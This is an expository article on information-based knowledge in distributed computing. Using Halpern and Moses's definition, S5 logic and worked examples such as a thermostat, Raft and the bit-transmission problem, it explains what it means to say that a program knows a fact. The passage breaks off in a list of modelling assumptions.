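# Information-based knowledge: what it means to say that a program knows a fact

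## Why people say that programs know things

Information-based knowledge is knowledge that people ascribe to something because of what its local information rules out. In the standard example, from computer networking, one program sends a packet to another, which returns a short acknowledgement. The engineer who designed the exchange explains that once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived, so it can discard its copy and send the next packet. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe such talk as customary among designers of distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work on a common task and communicate over a network. Nobody who talks this way supposes that the sender is aware of anything. Halpern and Moses gave a definition of knowledge under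 which the engineer's sentence is literally true and one can prove or refute other sentences like it.

A task such as delivering every packet in order concerns the whole system, but each machine can act only on the information it has locally, so designers keep asking what each machine knows at each step. The published proofs that such designs work avoided the word "know". Halpern and Moses complained that, as a result, the intuitive argument was lost in combinatorial proofs that few people could follow.

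### What makes the engineer's sentence true

A communications program is a state machine. Its state at any moment is everything it has stored, and a fixed set of rules, called its protocol, determines what it does next and which state it enters. One of the sender's rules might be "if the acknowledgement of packet 7 is in memory, delete packet 7 and send packet 8." That rule does not contain the word "know". Worse, the fact the engineer mentions, that packet 7 arrived, is about a different machine, whose memory the sender cannot inspect.

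The connection between the two machines runs through the other ways things could have gone. A run is one complete possible history of a system over time, and a scenario is a run at a particular time. Suppose the sender has transmitted packet 7 and heard nothing back. A. Jesse Jiryu Davis, who reviews the 1990 paper in three instalments on his blog emptysqua.re, lists the scenarios for the equivalent case of a general who has sent off a messenger:

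- the message was lost;
- it is still on its way;
- it arrived and the reply was lost;
- it arrived and the reply is still on its way.

The sender's local state, meaning all the information available to it at that time, is the same in all four cases, but the packet arrived in only two of them. So the sender does not know that the packet arrived, even if it did.

After the acknowledgement arrives, many scenarios still fit the sender's local state, since the receiver may by now have processed the packet, crashed, or lost power. But the receiver's protocol lets it acknowledge a packet only after the packet arrives, and the network delivers only messages that were sent. So the packet arrived in every scenario in which the sender has this acknowledgement, which makes the engineer's sentence true. A program knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible scenario that fits the program's local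 information, and the formal definition only makes "possible" and "fits" exact.

People reason about one another in the same way. Davis saw his partner Jennifer leave by the front door and has not seen her come back. He has not looked at the parking lot, so he cannot tell whether she took the car or went for a walk. She is out in both cases, so he knows that she is out.

The sender's memory alone does not determine whether it knows that the packet arrived. Suppose the receiver sent an acknowledgement every second, whether or not anything had arrived. The sender could have the same rules and the same bits in its memory, but the engineer's sentence would be false, even when the packet did get through. A claim about what a program knows is partly a claim about the rest of the system and what can happen in it.

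### Information, belief and knowledge

In the example, the information is the acknowledgement stored in memory, which by itself is a pattern of bits. The pattern rules out every situation that could not have produced it, and the program knows whatever is true in all the situations that remain.

A belief can be false, but knowledge is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true. Halpern and Moses treat this as the main difference between them. They allow an analyst to assign a processor any set of "believed" facts that depends only on the processor's own history. They speak of knowledge only where everything in the set is true in every scenario.

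Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of the same log on several machines, illustrates the difference between suspecting and knowing. One machine is the leader, and the others, the followers, expect to hear from it regularly. A follower that has heard nothing for a while may suspect that the leader has crashed, but as Davis remarks in his first instalment on emptysqua.re, it can never know this. A slow network would leave the follower in exactly the same local state. If the designer has the follower act on the leader's silence, the follower is acting on a guess that may be wrong, and the protocol has to remain safe when it is.

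### What the idea leaves out

The definition does not require feeling, self-awareness or a soul. The sender also need not store the sentence "packet 7 arrived" or be able to answer a question about the packet. Halpern and Moses note that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor that is not "aware" of it and has performed no computation to obtain it. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, which Halpern and Moses wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, calls this an "external" notion of knowledge because somebody outside the machine, such as the system's designer, ascribes the knowledge to it. The chapter extends the notion to message buffers and even to wires, and concedes that this may seem strange.

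The textbook makes a modest case for this thin notion of knowledge, saying that the definition captures one common use of the word "know" and is useful for analysing systems. It accepts that philosophers have good arguments against some of the properties that knowledge has under the definition, and it does not claim that there is a single right model of knowledge. Halpern and Moses likewise write that the question of what it means for a processor to know a fact has no unique correct answer. They suggest that for some purposes one may prefer to say that a processor knows only what is written in a designated part of its storage, its "database". On that stricter reading, our sender might know nothing about packet 7. The looser reading explains why the sender can safely delete its copy, whether or not it has the fact written down.

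### Where the idea came from

The logic is older than its use on computers. Philosophers have asked what knowledge is since the early Greeks, but according to the textbook, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge began with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book-length treatment. Hintikka analysed knowledge using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Someone with incomplete information considers several worlds possible, and knows whatever holds in all of them.

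The textbook's second chapter, *A Model for Knowledge*, illustrates this with an agent who knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but knows nothing about the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world the agent considers possible, but it is raining in London in only some of them. A reliable report of sunshine in London removes the rainy worlds, and with fewer worlds to consider, the agent knows more. The number of worlds grows quickly with ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to feed her hens, who has four scenarios to consider once she is also unsure whether there is a dog in the yard. These worlds can be ordinary possibilities, such as the ways a dealer could have distributed the cards in a poker game.

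During the 1960s, philosophers proposed axioms for knowledge and attacked each other's. Economists, linguists and computer scientists later took up the subject with more practical questions, such as what a robot must know to open a safe and when a database should answer "I don't know". They also cared more than the philosophers had about groups, in which each member has to consider what the others know.

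Halpern and Moses first presented their paper at a conference on distributed computing in 1984 and published the journal version in 1990. They acknowledge their debt to Hintikka and state exactly how the two accounts correspond. In theirs, the possible worlds are the scenarios of the system and the agents are its processors. A processor in one scenario "considers" another possible if it has the same view in both, where the view is whatever part of its history the analyst takes its knowledge to depend on. I think of a person as having some idea of what might be the case. The sender has no such idea and does not need one under this definition, because its local state and the rules of the system fix which scenarios count. Halpern and Moses credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with independently suggesting the first particular versions of the idea to them. Rosenschein's line of work became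 the theory of situated automata, which deals with machines embedded in an environment.

Other computer scientists were developing similar accounts. Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam published one in 1985 that Halpern and Moses consider the same type as their own. K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra, at the University of Texas, arrived at nearly the same definition with less philosophy. They call two computations of a system isomorphic with respect to a process (a running program) if that process goes through the same sequence of events in both. By their definition, a process knows a fact if the fact holds in every computation isomorphic to the actual one with respect to that process. Chandy and Misra wanted to replace arguments that trace a protocol step by step in the first person, where my message makes you "think that I am busy" and you act accordingly. They considered such arguments hard to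 understand and prone to error.

One example has five processes in a row, *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t*, which pass a single token back and forth between neighbours. The token starts at *p*. When *r* holds it, *r* knows that *q* knows that *p* does not have it. The token could have reached *r* only through *q*, and it could return to *p* only through *q*, so *q*'s own history is enough to rule out *p*. Similarly, *r* knows that *s* knows that *t* does not have the token. *r* can know these things because of the layout of the row and the rule for passing the token, even though no process has sent a message about who knows what.

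In line with the story of the London weather, Chandy and Misra also proved that receiving a message can only shrink the set of computations that a process cannot tell apart from the actual one, because it rules out those in which nobody sent that message. Sending a message never shrinks the set, so the sender of packet 7 learns nothing about its arrival from having sent it and has to wait for a reply.

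Computer scientists widely adopted the idea. The 1990 paper won the Gödel Prize in 1997 and the Dijkstra Prize in 2009, according to *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026), an obituary on the blog Computational Complexity. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph Y. Halpern* credits him with a standard framework for establishing that complex distributed systems are correct, and describes him as thinking of computing processes "as actors that know facts". Students still encounter the paper, which was the optional reading for the University of Washington's *Lecture 9* (2026), on knowledge.

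### Is it anthropomorphism?

Chandy and Misra were wary of this vocabulary. They use the words "in anthropomorphic terms" to introduce both the statement that processes "learn" and the statement that a process cannot distinguish two computations. Davis, who objects more bluntly, checks algorithms by writing them in TLA+, a formal specification language, and running a model checker, a program that searches the states a specification allows. He writes on emptysqua.re that when he reads a specification of Raft, he might think that in a certain state the leader knows that a majority of the machines have a log entry. "But that's anthropomorphism", he objects. The specification describes "a mindless state machine obeying if-then instructions".

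This is correct about the text of a specification, but the sentence about the leader may still be literally true. Davis gives the reason in his second instalment on emptysqua.re, where he discusses the paper's definition of knowledge. He reduces Raft to a leader, two followers and one log entry. Four yes-or-no variables describe whether each follower has received the entry and whether the leader has received an acknowledgement from each. Because a follower must receive the entry before acknowledging it, only nine states are possible. The leader's view consists of the two acknowledgement variables. The entry is safe once two of the three machines have it, and the leader always has its own copy.

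| Acknowledgements the leader has | States that fit its view | Of these, states with the entry on a majority | Does the leader know that a majority has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | No |
| From one particular follower only | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| From both followers | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Before any acknowledgement arrives, a majority of the machines may well have the entry already, but the leader does not know this. Four states are consistent with the leader's information, and in one of them neither follower has received anything. A single acknowledgement rules out that state. The leader then knows that a majority has the entry, but not whether two machines have it or all three.

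This exercise adds no mind or code to the leader. The nine states were in the specification before anyone asked what the leader knows. "The leader knows that a majority has the entry" is a statement about a set of those states, much like "the system never comes to a standstill", and no single if-then rule contains either statement. Davis thinks such claims are ready for automatic checking, and at the end of his third instalment on emptysqua.re he sets the goal of combining the logic of knowledge with TLA+ by analysing the graph of a specification's states. If a program can check the sentence, then the sentence has a definite truth value, and the complaint about anthropomorphism has to be about calling this property "knowledge". Philosophers disagree about whether it should be called that.

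## Knowledge as truth in every scenario the program cannot tell apart

Davis could determine what Raft's leader knows because he had a complete list of the system's states and had decided which part of each state belongs to the leader. The general definition works the same way but adds time, to cover systems that change. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) builds this definition from the states of the individual machines. A thermostat is enough to illustrate each step.

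### States, runs and scenarios

Suppose the temperature in a room is always a whole number of degrees from 16 to 22. A thermostat stores one bit, which is set to "cold" at 18 degrees or below and "warm" above that. The bit's value is the thermostat's local state. Everything else that matters to the analysis is the environment, which here is just the temperature. In a computer network, the environment might include the messages in transit and whether each line is working, although an analyst can also treat a message buffer as another agent with a local state.

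A global state combines the state of the environment with the local state of every program at one moment, such as "17 degrees, bit reads cold". Seven temperatures and two readings make fourteen combinations, but only seven can occur, because the temperature determines the bit. If all fourteen could occur, the bit would carry no information about the room.

A run assigns a global state to each moment of time, and Fagin and colleagues number the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. In one run of our system, the room starts at 17 degrees, warms by one degree at each step until it reaches 20, and stays there. The analyst chooses what counts as a step to suit the problem, such as one bet in a game of poker. A program need not know how many steps have passed, but if it does, that number is part of its local state.

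A scenario is a run at a particular time, and a system is a set of runs. The analyst expresses every assumption about what can happen by choosing which runs to include in the set. For example, an analyst who assumes that the network never delivers a message that nobody sent leaves out every run in which it does. Writing down the right set can be tedious even for a small system, and the textbook calls this "far more of an art than a science".

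### The definition

Two scenarios are indistinguishable to a program if it has the same local state in both. Halpern and Moses instead compare the program's views in the two scenarios. The local state is one of several possible views, and a more detailed view gives the program more knowledge.

The word "indistinguishable" can mislead because it suggests that someone tries to tell two things apart and fails. *A Model for Knowledge* notes that it uses the word loosely. A person in a windowless room understands how rain differs from sunshine and lacks only the information about which is outside. Indistinguishable scenarios can also occur at different times, even within a single run. When our room warms from 17 to 18 degrees, the bit still reads "cold", so the first two moments of that run are indistinguishable to the thermostat.

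The analyst also needs some facts for the program to know. These start from basic statements of the analyst's own, such as "the temperature is below 19", together with a rule that makes each of them true or false in each global state. Then, for a program *i* and a fact φ:

> K_i φ is true in a scenario if and only if φ is true in every scenario of the system that *i* cannot distinguish from that one.

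K_i φ reads "program *i* knows φ". Researchers still use this clause almost unchanged, for example in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025), which concerns protocols that machines use to agree on a value, and in *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025). In *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern says that it also applies to people bargaining and robots carrying out tasks.

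In Hintikka's tradition, a model of knowledge takes as given a relation that specifies which worlds an agent considers possible from each world. Sergot (2008), in *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, reports a common complaint that nobody can say what this relation stands for in a computer. In the information-based definition, it relates two worlds when the program's local state is the same in both, so people who agree about the system and about what each program stores must also agree about what each program knows.

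### What the thermostat knows

When the bit reads "cold", the temperature can be 16, 17 or 18 degrees. Each temperature covers many scenarios, because the room can be at 17 degrees in many runs and at many times, but we can group these scenarios together as long as we consider only facts about the present state of the room. The temperature is below 19 in all three cases, so the thermostat knows that it is below 19. It is 16 in only one of them, so the thermostat does not know that it is 16, even when it is. When the bit reads "warm", four temperatures are possible, all of them 19 degrees or higher, so the thermostat knows that the temperature is at least 19.

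The thermostat's local state therefore sorts the seven temperatures into two cells, "cold" {16, 17, 18} and "warm" {19, 20, 21, 22}. *A Model for Knowledge* explains that game theorists and economists usually work with such cells directly. They treat a fact as the set of states in which it is true, and an agent knows the fact in exactly those cells that lie wholly inside the set. "Below 20" is true at 16, 17, 18 and 19 degrees. That set contains all of the "cold" cell but only part of the "warm" one, so at 19 degrees the fact is true but the thermostat does not know it. "Below 18" is true only at 16 and 17 degrees, a set that contains neither cell, so the thermostat never knows it. To make the heating come on only when the thermostat knows that the room is below 18, an engineer would have to move the threshold or add a second bit.

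### Possibility, and knowledge about knowledge

A program *i* considers a statement φ possible if it does not know that φ is false, written ¬K_i ¬φ, where ¬ means "not". By the clause for K_i, this holds exactly when φ is true in at least one scenario that the program cannot distinguish from the actual one. On "cold", the thermostat considers it possible that the room is at 16 degrees. "Considers" here does not imply that the program examines the options. A program does not know *whether* φ exactly when it considers both φ and its negation possible.

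Because of this duality, ignorance is easier to prove than knowledge. A proof that a program knows a fact has to cover every scenario with the same local state, while one such scenario in which the fact is false is enough to refute the claim. Halpern and Moses point out that proofs about distributed systems had long used the second kind of argument. An author would describe two scenarios that one of the machines cannot tell apart and conclude that the machine has to act the same way in both. On their account, such authors were already reasoning about knowledge without using the word.

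The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. "The thermostat knows that it is below 19" is true in some scenarios and false in others, just like "it is below 19", so it can take the place of φ. To check whether *i* knows that *j* knows φ, we first collect every scenario in which *i* has the same local state as in the actual one. For each of these, we then collect every scenario in which *j* has the same local state as in that one. The claim is true if φ holds in every scenario collected in the second step.

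*A Model for Knowledge* illustrates this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Each of two players gets one card and the third lies face down, which makes six possible deals. Suppose that player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 can rule out every deal in which he does not hold A, which leaves one where player 2 holds B and one where she holds C. If she holds B, she cannot tell whether he has A or C, and if she holds C, she cannot tell whether he has A or B. Either way, she does not know that he has A, so player 1 knows that she does not know it. This reasoning relies on a deal in which player 1 holds B, even though he can see that he holds A. An analyst therefore cannot discard a scenario just because one agent can rule it out, since it may still affect what that agent knows about another agent's knowledge.

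One agent can also know that another knows whether something is true, without knowing whether it is true itself. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems as they run, has an example with two observers, *a* and *b*. The system picks a hidden value, 0 or 1. It emits a signal that only *a* can observe, and at the next step, if the value is 1, it emits a signal that only *b* can observe. After that step *b* knows the value, because a signal means 1 and no signal means 0. Observer *a* has seen the same thing either way, so it does not know the value. But *b* knows the value in both cases that fit what *a* has seen, so *a* knows that *b* knows whether it is 1.

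### Getting one bit across a bad line

The bit-transmission problem, which Fagin and colleagues use in several chapters, shows how the definition applies to a real protocol. A sender S starts with one bit, 0 or 1, and has to communicate it to a receiver R. The line between them may lose any message in either direction, but it does not alter messages, and a message that gets through arrives in the round in which it was sent. S sends the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement. R sends nothing until it receives the bit, and from the next round on it sends an acknowledgement in every round.

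S starts in state 0 or 1, depending on its bit, and moves to state (0,ack) or (1,ack) when an acknowledgement arrives. R starts in state λ and moves to state 0 or 1 when it receives the bit. The textbook deliberately keeps these states small, so they do not record how many rounds have passed or how many messages have arrived.

The sender S has four states and the receiver R has three, which makes twelve pairs. Sergot finds that the protocol can reach only six of them. S cannot be in state 0 while R is in state 1, because the line does not alter messages. Nor can S be in state (0,ack) while R is in state λ, because R acknowledges only what it has received. The table shows the three reachable pairs in which the bit is 0. The other three are the same pairs with 1 in place of 0.

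| State of S, state of R | S has the same state in | R has the same state in | Does R know the bit? | Does S know that R knows it? | Does R know that S has an acknowledgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, λ | 0, 0 | 1, λ | No | No | No |
| 0, 0 | 0, λ | (0,ack), 0 | Yes | No | No |
| (0,ack), 0 | no other pair | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

R knows the bit as soon as it receives it, since S's bit is 0 in both pairs where R is in state 0. Before that, R cannot tell whether S's bit is 0 or 1. But it already knows that S knows the bit, because S's local state contains the bit in every scenario.

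While S is in state 0, it cannot tell whether R has the bit, because S's state is the same in both cases. The acknowledgement rules out the case in which R is still in state λ. R knows the bit in the only pair that remains, so S now knows that R knows it, written K_S K_R (bit = 0).

R cannot know that S has received R's acknowledgement, because R is in state 0 both before and after it arrives. More memory would not help. S stops sending once it has an acknowledgement, so a receiver that counted rounds would notice that messages were no longer arriving. But the same would happen if S were still sending and every message were getting lost, and the system contains such runs for any length of silence. R does know that S stops after receiving an acknowledgement, because that is part of the protocol and so holds in every run, but it cannot know whether S has stopped.

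If S acknowledges R's acknowledgement, R can stop too, but S can never safely stop because it cannot know that this new message arrived. A further acknowledgement from R would leave R with the same problem. Adding messages therefore never gives the two machines common knowledge of the bit.

What S and R know explains the protocol's rules, although the rules never mention knowledge. If S stopped before it knew that R knew the bit, R might never receive it. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) writes the protocol explicitly in terms of knowledge. S may send the bit while it does not know that R knows it. R may acknowledge while it knows the bit but does not know that S knows that R knows it. In the textbook's system, R never learns that S knows this, so R must keep acknowledging forever.

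A better line changes what S knows. As *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* observes, if every message from S is certain to arrive in the round in which S sends it, then S knows that R has the bit without any acknowledgement. (S does need some record of having sent it. With only the bit in its local state, it could not distinguish the moment after sending from the moment before.)

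### Why this knowledge obeys S5

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive, because every scenario has the same local state as itself. It is symmetric, because if X has the same local state as Y, then Y has the same local state as X. It is transitive, because if X has the same local state as Y, and Y has the same local state as Z, then X has the same local state as Z. These properties hold trivially for having the same value of any attribute, such as the same birthday. Together with the clause for K_i, they yield the laws of the logic called S5. *A Model for Knowledge* proves each law in a few lines.

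**If program i knows φ (K_i φ), then φ is true.** The program can never rule out the actual scenario, because its local state is the one it has in that scenario. So if φ is true in every scenario it cannot rule out, φ is true in the actual one. A sender that knows a packet arrived can therefore delete its copy without any further check.

**A program knows the consequences of what it knows: if K_i φ and K_i (φ implies ψ), then K_i ψ.** In every scenario the program cannot rule out, φ is true and φ implies ψ, so ψ is true there too. A thermostat that knows that it is below 19 degrees also knows that it is below 20. But the same law means that anything that stores a large number knows the number's prime factors, even if no computer could find them in a lifetime. This property is called logical omniscience. It does not depend on reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity. Both it and the next law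 follow from the word "every" in the definition.

**If φ is true in every scenario of the system, then every program always knows φ.** Our thermostat knows that the room is never warmer than 22 degrees, and R knows S's protocol, although neither stores these facts. But a program may not know a fact that merely happens to be true in the current scenario. For example, when R is in state λ, the bit has a value, but R does not know it.

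**If a program knows φ, it also knows that it knows φ (K_i φ implies K_i K_i φ).** Suppose that *i* knows φ in scenario X, and let Y be any scenario where *i* has the same local state as in X. If *i* has the same local state in a scenario Z as in Y, then by transitivity it has the same local state in Z as in X, so φ is true in Z. Therefore *i* knows φ in Y. Since Y was any scenario that *i* cannot distinguish from X, *i* knows in X that it knows φ.

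**If a program *i* does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ (¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ).** Suppose that *i* does not know φ in scenario X. Then φ is false in some scenario U where *i* has the same local state as in X. Let Y be any scenario where *i* also has that local state. By symmetry and transitivity, *i* cannot distinguish Y from U, so it does not know φ in Y either. Since this holds for every scenario that *i* cannot distinguish from X, *i* knows in X that it does not know φ.

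For a programmer, the last two laws both mean that whether *i* knows φ depends only on *i*'s local state. A designer who has worked out that S should keep sending "while it does not know that R knows the bit" can therefore always replace the condition with a test of something S stores, in this case whether an acknowledgement has arrived. If S could know this in one scenario but not in another with the same local state, no program could carry out the instruction.

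Sergot states the standard result that S5, with one knowledge operator for each agent, is complete for systems in general, which means that every law of knowledge that holds in all of them follows from the laws above. A particular kind of system may obey further laws. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, show this with two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact *p*. Alice does not know whether *p* is true. She does know that if *p* is true, Bob knows it, and that if *p* is false, Bob does not know that it is false. S5 allows this state of knowledge but leaves open whether Alice can ever reach it.

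Let *p* be "it is raining in San Francisco", and suppose that the robots first observe the weather separately, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. Now suppose that *p* is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false. But if Bob told Alice that he does not know *p*, she could conclude that *p* is false, and the robots would have learned this just by talking, although neither knew it before. That is impossible, so *p* must be true. The same argument works in every scenario that fits Alice's information, so Alice knows *p*. This contradicts our assumption that she does not, so she can never be in this state.

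Now let *p* be "the line between Alice and Bob is up", and let Alice send Bob a greeting. If the line is up, Bob receives the greeting and knows that the line is up. If it is down, Bob receives nothing and cannot know that it is down, since Alice might not have sent anything. Alice does not know whether the line is up, so she is in the state that was impossible in the first system. The earlier argument fails here because it assumed that Bob could send her a message whether or not *p* was true. The laws of S5 hold in both systems, but the first system also obeys a law that does not follow from them.

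### Knowing that it does not know

Of these laws, the one about ignorance seems least applicable to a thermostat. Philosophers have objected to it as a law of human knowledge because people are often unaware of how much they don't know. Fagin and colleagues accepted in 1986 that it is controversial for some notions of knowledge, but not for the external notion they were using. Sergot likewise warns his students not to read S5 as a description of how agents reason.

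When its bit reads "cold", the thermostat does not know that the temperature is 16 degrees, and it knows that it does not know this. The second claim means that at each of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, the bit has a reading that it also has at some temperature other than 16. Readers can check this against the list of seven temperatures. One bit cannot hold a report on the thermostat's ignorance as well as a temperature reading, but it does not have to. The thermostat does not inspect itself, and the claim would still be true if it could.

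Further layers of self-knowledge also require nothing extra. The thermostat knows that it is below 19 at 16, 17 and 18 degrees, and it knows that it knows this at the same three temperatures, and so on without limit. When the layers involve two programs, each step takes a message, if it is possible at all. In the table above, R knows the bit in the second row, S knows only in the third that R knows it, and R never knows that S knows that R knows it.

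People fail to know their own ignorance when they do not notice that something is missing. For example, a guard might always recognise a fire alarm when it rings, but never realise on a quiet night that the quiet means there is no alarm. He rules out a quiet night when the alarm rings, but on a quiet night he does not rule out that it is ringing. The relation "considers possible" is therefore not symmetric, and the law fails. On the quiet night the guard does not know that the alarm is ringing, but he cannot rule out a situation in which he would know it, so he does not know that he does not know. A program cannot overlook an absence in this way. Its local state includes the bits that read 0 as well as those that read 1, so the absence of a signal separates scenarios just as well as its presence does. That is how observer *b*, in the lecture notes' example, knew that the hidden value was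 0.

The law has a consequence that *A Model for Knowledge* sets as an exercise, which is that if φ is false, then *i* knows that it does not know φ. Nobody can know something false, so *i* does not know φ, and by the law it knows that it does not. When the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat knows that it does not know that the room is at 21. No person has this knowledge about every falsehood, since people who are confidently wrong usually think that they know.

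## What counts as local information and as a possible scenario

Two people who accept the definition can still disagree about what a given thermostat knows, because each must choose a view, which determines which scenarios are indistinguishable, and a set of runs, which determines which scenarios are possible. Halpern and Moses restrict the choice of view only by requiring that a program with the same history in two scenarios have the same view in both. No choice of view can therefore give a program knowledge that its history does not support.

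### From a fixed view to a complete history

Suppose the temperature in the thermostat's room always starts at 16 degrees, stays between 16 and 22, and changes by at most one degree per step. In one run, the temperatures at steps 0 to 4 are 16, 17, 18, 18 and 19. The bit reads "cold" at steps 0 to 3 and "warm" at step 4. What the thermostat knows about the temperature at step 4 depends on the view.

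| What the view contains | Temperatures still possible at step 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that ever changes | 16 to 22 |
| The current reading | 19 to 22 |
| The current reading and the time | 19 or 20 |
| The order of the readings, without repetitions or times | 19 to 22 |
| The reading at every step so far | 19 |

Knowing the time helps because a room that starts at 16 degrees cannot be above 20 after four steps. A full record of the readings helps more because the bit read "cold" one step ago, so the room was at 18 or below and can have warmed by only one degree since. Without times, the record is just "cold, warm", and it stays the same if the room goes on to reach 22. The thermostat still knows from this record that the room has not dropped below 19 since first reaching it. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013), which is about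 automatically checking claims about knowledge, uses three of these views: the current observation, the observation plus the time, and a full record.

A thermostat with one bit of memory cannot store a full record of its past. Halpern and Moses nevertheless allow an analyst to define what the thermostat knows by its complete history, meaning its initial state and everything it has sent and received since, in order. A program can then know things of which it has kept no trace. This definition sets a useful upper limit, though it sounds odd as a description of the thermostat, because no thermostat with the same sensor could know more about the room, however much memory it had. Halpern and Moses therefore prefer the complete history for proving that a task is impossible. When a program can do a task using a view that includes much less of the history, that may suggest an efficient design.

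The view can also be less than the program's current state. Halpern and Moses mention the contents of its memory and the position of its program counter, which marks the next instruction to run. Suppose our packet sender stores only the current packet's number, 7, and its program counter is at the instruction to delete that packet. It can reach this instruction only after an acknowledgement. If the view is just the memory, the sender knows that the current packet is number 7, but not whether it has arrived. With just the program counter as its view, it knows that the current packet has arrived, but not which packet it is. The sender knows that packet 7 has arrived only if its view includes both.

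For programs that share variables, Peled and Schewe (2011), in *Practical Distributed Control Synthesis*, define two views of a process. The wider view contains everything the process can read or write, and the narrower one contains only what no other process can change. In one of their examples, two processes compete for a token that only one can hold at a time. On the wider view, a waiting process that sees the token is gone knows that the other process has it. On the narrower view it does not know this, because the token is not its own. Peled and Schewe use the wider view when a process decides alone. They use the narrower one when several processes pool their information, because another process could take the token while they are still collecting the information.

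### Forgetting

If the thermostat's view is its current reading, it forgets past temperatures. Once the room has warmed up and cooled down again, the bit reads "cold", just as it would if the room had never been warm, so the thermostat does not know that the room was ever warm. In general, a program can forget whenever different histories lead to the same view. A program cannot forget if its view is its complete history. As Halpern and Moses put it, if such a program knows something at one time, it will always know that it once knew it.

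Fagin and colleagues define perfect recall for programs whose view is their local state. Such a program has perfect recall if, whenever it is in the same local state in two scenarios, it has gone through the same sequence of local states in both, ignoring consecutive repetitions. The sender and receiver in the bit-transmission problem have perfect recall by this definition, although neither counts messages. The receiver's state changes at most once, from "nothing received" to holding the bit, so its current state determines the whole sequence.

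Even a program with perfect recall can stop knowing something. A program with a clock knows at three o'clock that it is three o'clock, but it no longer knows this an hour later. A program that does not know φ knows that it does not, and it loses this knowledge when it learns φ. The textbook shows that perfect recall preserves knowledge of stable facts, which remain true once they are true, such as the fact that packet 7 has arrived.

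*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* points out that a program with perfect recall may need infinitely many local states, because it may have infinitely many histories to tell apart. In a finite system, however, a program can know about the present without keeping a log. Peled and Schewe describe a construction that tracks the set of global states the system could be in, given everything the program has observed, and updates this set after each observation. But the number of such sets can be exponential in the number of global states.

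Our thermostat needs little memory to track which temperatures are possible. Seven temperatures can form 128 sets, but only nine of these come up if the room starts at 16 degrees and the thermostat takes a reading at every step. After the first "warm" the set is {19}, after a second it is {19, 20}, and the first "cold" after any number of "warm" readings makes it {18}. Four bits are enough to distinguish nine sets, so a thermostat with four bits could know as much about the current temperature as one that stored every reading.

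The textbook recommends starting an analysis with perfect recall, because it is often unclear in advance what information will be relevant. The analyst can then work out how much the programs could forget without invalidating the result.

The other extreme is a view that never changes. A program with this view cannot rule out any scenario, but it still knows every fact that is true in all of them. Halpern and Moses note that if every program had such a view, these facts would even be common knowledge. This knowledge comes entirely from the analyst's choice of runs, not from anything a program has observed.

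### Same program, different runs

Suppose the view is again the current reading, and an engineer replaces the sensor with a cheaper one that can be wrong by one degree either way. The code stays the same, so the bit still reads "cold" whenever the sensor reports 18 degrees or less. But now a room at 19 degrees can also produce "cold". This reading therefore leaves 16 to 19 degrees possible, and the thermostat knows only that the temperature is below 20. "Warm" leaves 18 to 22 degrees possible.

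The thermostat loses this knowledge even in a run in which the sensor is always right. At 17 degrees, it does not know that the room is below 19, because the bit would be the same if the room were at 19 and the sensor read one degree low. Recording every reading would not restore the knowledge, because however many "cold" readings there were, the room could have warmed to 19 degrees and stayed there, with the sensor one degree low throughout. An analyst who knows how often the sensor errs can attach probabilities to these scenarios, but an improbable scenario counts just as much against knowledge as a probable one.

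Adding scenarios can only reduce what a program knows about plain facts such as the temperature, but it can increase what the program knows about its own ignorance. When the cheaper sensor reads "cold", the thermostat knows that it does not know that the room is below 19. This would be false with the accurate sensor.

Removing possible scenarios can increase what a program knows. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives the example of a program whose local state contains the variable y, while another variable, x, belongs to the environment and never changes. If x can start at any whole number from 0 upwards, the program never knows that x is 0, even when it is. If x is 0 in every initial state, the program always knows that x is 0, although x is not in its local state. Peled and Schewe use the same effect in designing controllers. A controller that blocks certain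 actions makes some states unreachable, and the processes may know more as a result.

Assumptions about timing also determine which runs a system contains. Fagin and colleagues define a kind of system with no limits on how slowly a process works or how long a message takes. For every run, the system also contains a run in which the same events take twice as long, and others with arbitrarily long gaps between events. A process in such a system never knows how much time has passed. If instead every process acts at every step in every run, a process can tell from its own progress how many steps the others have taken.

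### When the choice of runs changes the laws

The choice of runs can also affect which general laws knowledge obeys. Fisher and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, found that considering only certain sets of global states leads to definitions of knowledge with "fundamentally different properties". For example, the robot Alice might not know whether *p* is true, but know two things about the robot Bob: if *p* is true, he knows that it is true, and if *p* is false, he does not know that it is false. She can be in this state when *p* is "the line is up", but never when *p* is about the weather.

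Fagin and colleagues traced the difference to three assumptions in their 1986 paper. In their model, the environment stays the same throughout a run, and here it is simply rain or no rain. The assumptions are:

- the robots never forget;
- what each robot can observe at the start depends only on the environment, and any observations that the robots could make separately they could also make together;
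- the environment has no influence on what happens after that, so the same initial observations could lead to the same exchange of messages in any weather.

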